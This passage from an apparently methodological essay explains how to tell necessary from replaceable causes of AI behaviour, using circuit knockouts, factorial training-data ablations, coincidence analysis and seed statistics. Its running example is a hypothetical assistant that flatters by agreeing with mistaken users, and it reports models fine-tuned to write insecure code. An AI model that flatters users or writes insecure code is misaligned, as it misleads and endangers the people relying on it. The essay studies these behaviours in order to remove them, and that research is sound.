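A subset-minimal circuit corresponds to Mackie's minimal sufficient set. Single knockouts can establish only local minimality, which means that no component can be removed on its own without breaking the circuit. The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other, so removing only one of them changes the output. If both are removed, v₁ gives the right output alone. In the full network, five of the six single knockouts change the output for some inputs, although one component would be enough. Testing components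 one at a time can therefore make two components look necessary when the network could do without both, just as it can make redundant components look irrelevant.

If adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a property that Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity, then removing parts one by one for as long as the circuit still works leads to a subset-minimal circuit. Removing any remaining part or group of parts would break such a circuit. There is reason to doubt that monotonicity always holds, because some of GPT-2's attention heads push against the right name, and adding heads like these could break a working circuit.

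Monotonicity also makes it possible to identify circuits from knockouts. Hadad and colleagues define a blocking set as a group of parts whose removal breaks every working circuit. Suppose the assistant flatters if head C works together with either head A or head B. The minimal working circuits are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal blocking sets are {C} and {A, B}. Knocking out A or B alone changes nothing, but knocking out both ends the flattery. Hadad and colleagues prove that the smallest group with at least one member in every blocking set is a smallest working circuit. In this example, that group is {A, C} or {B, C}. The developers can therefore find both circuits from knockouts, provided they also knock out groups of heads.

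The main obstacle to knocking out components in groups is the number of possible groups. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Hadad and colleagues worked with much smaller image classifiers and stopped at groups of three.

### Clamping features at run time and during fine-tuning

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) describes a removal that had no effect in a finished model but was followed by a complete change when combined with further training. The experiments began with small models fine-tuned on insecure code that carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE". The warnings did not help much. The models wrote insecure code in 76.7% of tests, compared with 83.3% after fine-tuning on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% without fine-tuning.

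Enkhbayar then identified four internal features that were unusually active when a model produced such code. Clamping them to zero while the model was writing left the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with the features clamped reduced the rate to 0%. Enkhbayar's explanation is that redundant circuits compensate when the features are set to zero during a run, whereas further training changes the weights that store the behaviour.

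The results also fit a simpler explanation. The four features may accompany insecure code without helping to produce it, in which case nothing had to compensate for them, and the fine-tuning alone may have stopped the model from writing insecure code. Enkhbayar reports no control model that went through the same fine-tuning without clamping. If such a model also reached 0%, the clamping would have been irrelevant. A more direct test of redundancy would be to clamp the four features in the finished model and see whether others become more active, as McGrath and colleagues did with layers.

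An organism that develops without a gene sometimes shows milder effects than one that loses the gene's function later, because other genes can become more active during development and take over part of the missing gene's work. Enkhbayar found the reverse in a model, whose behaviour survived a sudden knockout better than training with certain features clamped. Training with clamped features gives a model a chance to adapt, but it adapts towards whatever its training text favours. If the fine-tuning examples favoured secure code, they would not have pushed the model to rebuild the old behaviour by another route.

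## Experiments that separate necessary causes from replaceable ones

Many ablation studies, like Enkhbayar's experiment, are hard to interpret because one run is missing. To tell whether a cause is necessary or replaceable, researchers have to see how the behaviour responds to several combinations of factors. They usually have to choose which combinations to test, but with three data sources they can test them all.

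### Eight runs

Suppose the flattering assistant's training text includes forum text (A), customer-service transcripts (B) and scripted dialogues in which an assistant flatters a user (C). The model learns from A how people flatter each other and from B to treat its user as a customer. A and B together are enough to make it flattering, though neither is without the other, and C is enough alone. The developers, who don't know this, train one model on each combination of sources and keep the rest of the training recipe fixed. They call a model flattering if it agrees with mistaken users in at least 30 of 100 conversations.

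| Run | Forum text (A) | Transcripts (B) | Dialogues (C) | Flatters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

Removing one source at a time from run 1 gives runs 2, 3 and 4. All three models flatter, so no source seems to matter. When the dialogues are already missing, as in run 2, removing either the forum text (run 6) or the transcripts (run 5) ends the flattery.

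To recover the formula, they look for the smallest combinations that always come with flattery:

1. All four models trained on the dialogues flatter, so C is sufficient in this recipe. A is not sufficient, because of run 5, and B is not, because of run 6.
2. Both models trained on A and B together flatter. Since neither is sufficient alone, "A and B" is a minimal sufficient set.
3. Every flattering model has either A and B, or C. The formula needs both alternatives, because run 2 has only the first and run 7 only the second.

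The model therefore flatters exactly when its training text includes the dialogues, or both the forum text and the transcripts. The dialogues are sufficient on their own, while the forum text and the transcripts are INUS conditions. No source is necessary across all eight recipes, but among the recipes without the dialogues, the forum text and the transcripts are both necessary. To end the flattery in the full recipe, the developers have to remove the dialogues and either the forum text or the transcripts.

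Average effects would hide this structure. Removing the dialogues ends the flattery in three of the four possible backgrounds, and removing either the forum text or the transcripts alone ends it in one of four. The averages of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4 don't show that the forum text and the transcripts work only as a pair. The developers also can't tell from the table which set produced the flattery in run 1, where both sets are complete.

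### Inferring such formulas from many cases

Social scientists often want formulas of this kind for countries or hospitals, which they can't experiment on. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed qualitative comparative analysis for this purpose in the 1980s. Researchers sort their cases into a truth table like the one above, with a row for each combination of conditions, and then use logic to remove whatever is redundant.

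Michael Baumgartner's coincidence analysis has the same aim but works from the bottom up, testing single factors first, then pairs, then larger combinations, as in the three steps above (Whitaker, Sperber and colleagues, 2020, *Coincidence analysis*). Whitaker and colleagues applied it to vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, in 21 Swedish counties. An earlier regression analysis had linked high uptake only to offering the vaccine in schools. Using coincidence analysis, they found two routes to an uptake of at least 65%: offering the vaccine in all schools, or offering it in some schools with media coverage. On this reading, media coverage is an INUS condition that the regression had missed.

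The result is suggestive at best. One county, Skåne, followed the second route but still had low uptake, and five longer formulas accounted for it equally well. The 12 candidate factors allowed 6,144 combinations, far too many for 21 counties, so Whitaker and colleagues kept five factors and merged two of them. They also chose the 65% threshold partly because it gave them the most varied set of cases.

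In *cna*, a guide to software for coincidence analysis, Baumgartner and Ambühl set out two assumptions. The first is determinism, meaning the same complete cause always has the same effect. The second is a homogeneous background, meaning unmeasured causes that affect the outcome by other routes do not vary between cases. Developers who train their own models can come close to meeting the second assumption by fixing the rest of the training recipe, but someone who surveys published assistants has no control over how they were trained.

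Showing that a factor is irrelevant is much harder than showing that it is relevant. One pair of runs with the same background, such as runs 2 and 6, is enough to establish that the forum text is a cause. Establishing that it is not a cause would require ruling out such a pair in every background.

Untested combinations are a common problem. Suppose that in a survey of published assistants, no company has used just one of A and B without also using C, so that runs 5 and 6 are missing. Every assistant trained on forum text now flatters. The formulas "A or C" and "B or C" both fit perfectly, and both are simpler than the true one. According to Cooper and Glaesser, in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*, Ragin's standard procedure gives three solutions in such cases:

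- The complex solution treats missing combinations as if they did not produce the outcome. Here it gives the true formula, but only because the missing assistants would not in fact have flattered.
- The parsimonious solution fills the gaps in whatever way makes the formula shortest, which gives "A or C" or "B or C".
- The intermediate solution fills them only where existing theory supports it.

In *Data Imbalances in Coincidence Analysis*, Swiatczak and Baumgartner tested how gaps and noise affect coincidence analysis, using data simulated from 1,000 known causal structures. When about 35% of the possible combinations were missing but the data were otherwise accurate, the method returned at least one correct formula in 98% to 100% of trials. A formula counts as correct if it contains no false claims, so "A or C" would count even though it leaves out B. On average, the formulas captured 73%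 to 91% of the true structure.

Noise did more harm, especially when the outcome was very common. When 90% of the cases had the outcome, about two in five analyses of noisy data gave only false formulas. So developers who study a behaviour that nearly every recipe produces need to include some recipes drastic enough to eliminate it.

*The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2016) discusses an older objection by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, that truth tables can yield formulas even from random data. The same objection applies to the eight runs, with only one model per combination. Eight runs allow 2⁸ = 256 patterns of results, and some formula fits each pattern perfectly, so a perfect fit proves nothing. Suppose the model in run 8 had flattered by chance. The formula would then be "(A and B) or C or (neither A nor B)", and the developers might invent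 a reason why leaving out both A and B causes flattery. Users of these methods guard against such accidents by requiring a minimum number of cases for each combination, which for developers means training several models per combination.

### Cheaper designs and their assumptions

Testing every combination of k sources takes 2ᵏ runs, so three sources take eight. If each run cost as much as the largest Olmo 3 model, eight would cost $22 million, and repeating each with five seeds would bring the total to $110 million. Developers can save money by running fewer combinations, but then they need an assumption to estimate the missing results.

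The usual ablation study consists of a run with the full recipe and, for each source, a run with only that source removed. In the example, these are runs 1 to 4. They leave the other four results unknown, so 2⁴ = 16 formulas remain possible. The number falls to nine if adding a source never stops a behaviour, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity in their work on circuits. Under the same assumption, runs 2, 5, 6 and 7 would have determined the results of all eight recipes. Since C alone produces flattery, every recipe with C does, and since neither A nor B does so alone, the recipe with no sources doesn't either. The developers could only know in hindsight that these were the best four runs, but the comparison shows how little they learn from removing single sources from a full recipe.

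Monotonicity can fail in training, because adding data can make a behaviour less common. For example, adding encyclopaedia articles might suppress flattery, and Tice and colleagues found that adding text about misalignment throughout training lowered the final rate of misaligned choices.

A fractional factorial design is a planned selection of combinations in which each source is present in half of the runs. For three sources, one such design consists of runs 1, 5, 6 and 7. To estimate a source's effect, developers subtract the share of flattering models without it from the share with it:

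- Forum text: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- Transcripts: 1/2 − 1/2 = 0
- Dialogues: 2/2 − 0/2 = 1

The dialogues seem to be the only cause. The other four runs form an equally good design in theory, but there each source has an effect of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, so the three seem equally important. Both answers are wrong because each estimate mixes a source's own average effect with the interaction between the other two. The four-run design works only if sources do not interact, but the AND and OR patterns that the developers want to find are interactions. Larger designs need weaker assumptions. For five sources, 16 of the 32 runs are enough to estimate all five single effects and all ten pairwise interactions, provided that no group of three or more sources interacts.

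If the flattery continues after developers remove a whole group of sources, they can conclude that none of those sources is necessary without assuming anything about how the sources interact. They need to assume monotonicity only to claim that the flattery would also continue if they removed any part of the group. If the flattery stops, they might split the group in half and test each half. This quickly finds a single responsible source, but it fails if two sources can replace each other and end up in different halves.

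To find one sufficient set, the developers can remove sources one at a time, putting back any whose removal stops the flattery. Hadad and colleagues describe this procedure for circuits. For ten sources, it takes ten runs after the first. The result depends on the order of removal. If they start with the forum text, they discard it and then the transcripts, which leaves the dialogues. If they start with the dialogues, they are left with the forum text and the transcripts. Given monotonicity, each result is a minimal sufficient set, but a team that goes through the list only once might mistake the members of the set it finds for necessary causes.

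A fourth way to save money is to use small proxy models. A model with a tenth of the weights, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute, so all eight combinations together would use less than a tenth of the compute of one full-size run. The developers must then assume that the same formula holds at both sizes, which can fail. In the experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, the effect of filtering on "himself" changed direction with scale. Scale could also turn an OR into an AND. If a small model learns less from each source, it may need all three to reach 30 agreements, while a larger one reaches 30 with the dialogues alone. It is safer to use small models to choose candidates, and then repeat the decisive pair of runs, such as runs 2 and 6, at full size.

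### Chance, thresholds and "no effect"

So far each recipe has had one result, but two models trained on the same data can behave differently. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. On this view, an example's influence is

distributional influence = difference between (the distribution of the behaviour over runs with the example) and (the distribution over runs without it)

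The difference can be measured as a change in the average, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, the results in one distribution would have to move to match the other. These measures can disagree. Suppose every model trained with forum text agrees with mistaken users in 60 conversations out of 100. Without the forum text, half of the models agree in 25 and half in 95. The average is still 60, so the difference in averages is zero, but the Wasserstein distance is 35. If a model counts as flattering when it agrees in at least 30 conversations, every run with forum text produces a flattering model, but only half of the runs without it do. Models can therefore become flattering without the forum text, but training needs it to produce flattery reliably.

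Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small regression task. Removing one training point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. They also argue that noise explains some reported failures of leave-one-out estimates, because removing one example from a large data set changes the distribution of results so little that it takes many runs to see the change. An estimate may describe that distribution well and still fail to predict what one retrained model does.

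The effect of the random seed varies widely between experiments. In *ReuScope*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained medical-image classifiers with ten seeds per condition. Across the main training sets, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, probably in part because all the models started from the same pretrained network. When they removed one small source from the training data and tested on its 165 images, the standard deviation was 5.7 points. It reached 17 points in the grammar models that Yang and colleagues trained from scratch.

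If s is the standard deviation between seeds and n the number of runs per recipe, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two recipes is roughly

t × s × √(2/n)

where t is about 2.8 for three runs per recipe and 2.1 for ten. With a standard deviation of 8 points, the margin is 18 points for three runs and 7.5 for ten. Developers who train three models of each kind and see no difference have not ruled out a drop of 15 points. Instead of "no effect", they should report the largest drop that their data leave possible.

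Researchers who want to claim that a removal makes practically no difference should first set a limit, the largest difference they would ignore, and then check that the whole margin of error lies within it. Choi and colleagues did this for a change of 66 training images, with a limit of 1 point. The difference was 0.92 points, but its 90% interval ran from 0.45 to 1.40, so they could not call the two training sets equivalent. They also acknowledge that nothing outside their own experiments supports that limit.

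A claim that a behaviour was eliminated also needs an upper bound. If a retrained assistant never agrees in 100 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence. The uncertainty about the training recipe is much larger. If all five models trained without forum text stay below the threshold, up to 45% of further runs with that recipe could still produce a flattering model, at the same confidence level. Lowering this figure to 5% would require 59 runs, all below the threshold.

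The choice of threshold can even change the formula. Suppose the eight models had agreed with mistaken users at these rates:

| Sources in the training text | Agreements per 100 |
|---|---|
| None, only A, or only B | 3 |
| C, with at most one of A and B | 25 |
| A and B | 40 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

With a threshold of 20, the formula is "(A and B) or C". With a threshold of 30 it is "A and B", which no longer includes the dialogues. With a threshold of 50 it is "A and B and C", so all three sources seem necessary. Developers should publish the rates with the formula so that readers can see whether the formula depends on the threshold.

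### Matched removals and adding a source back

Choi and colleagues used the same random-removal control as Misra and Mahowald in an audit of Capsule Vision 2024. This was a competition to recognise ten kinds of findings, such as ulcers, in images from a camera that patients swallow. Kvasir-Capsule, one of four sources, supplied 27,011 of the 37,607 training images. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average share of correct answers across the ten classes.

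| Training images | All test images | Test images from the other three sources |
|---|---|---|
| All 37,607 | 82.5% | 74.5% |
| Random 10,596 | 77.9% | 69.5% |
| 10,591 without Kvasir-Capsule | 61.2% | 75.9% |
| 10,591, with as many images per class as in the row above | 73.8% | 39.1% |

Removing Kvasir-Capsule lowered accuracy by 21 points, while removing a similar number of random images lowered it by less than 5, so having fewer training images can't alone explain the drop. But on test images from the other sources, removing Kvasir-Capsule raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Choi and colleagues add that every Kvasir-Capsule recording in the competition had frames in both the training and the test images, often next to each other. Part of the drop may therefore come from losing near-copies of the test images, but this experiment cannot show how much.

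Controls can introduce differences of their own, as in the last row. To match the number of images per class, Choi and colleagues took Kvasir-Capsule images first and filled the gaps from other sources. Some classes then came entirely from one source, so a model could guess the class by recognizing the source, which may explain the drop to 39.1%.

They also added 284 Kvasir-Capsule images back to the training set that had excluded them, and trained with four seeds. Accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.5%, which recovers 44% of the loss with about 1% as many images as they had removed. A leaky filter could therefore hide much of a source's effect. But 84 of the 284 images were also test images, and there was no control run with 284 extra images from elsewhere. The result shows that adding back a few of these images restores a lot of accuracy on this test, but not that the models regained a general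 skill.

Retraining with the whole source added back only repeats the original recipe, so developers learn more by restoring part of the source or an edited version. For example, they could add back the forum threads with all the compliments deleted. If the flattery returns, it does not depend on the compliments. A parallel run with the same amount of other text would show whether any extra text has this effect.

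### The strongest supported sentence for each result

The table below assumes that the developers trained several models per recipe, compared removing source A with a matched random removal, and checked that the models could still hold a conversation. For the fourth result, they also need a run that removes only C. If that run also ends the flattery, C is necessary in this recipe, and they have learned nothing about A.

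| Result | Strongest sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| The behaviour vanishes without A | "In this recipe, A was a cause of the behaviour and was necessary for it to reach our threshold." |
| The behaviour weakens without A | "In this recipe, A raised the rate by about this many points, and the rest of the recipe was enough for what remained." |
| The behaviour persists without A | "A is not necessary in any range of recipes that includes this one, and removing it here lowers the rate by at most this many points." |
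| The behaviour persists without A and without C, but vanishes without both | "A is a replaceable cause. The behaviour needs it when C is absent, but not when C is present." |
| The behaviour vanishes without A and returns when part of A is added back, but not when the same amount of other text is added | "Together with the rest of this recipe, the restored part of A is enough for the behaviour, and the amount of text alone does not explain its return." |
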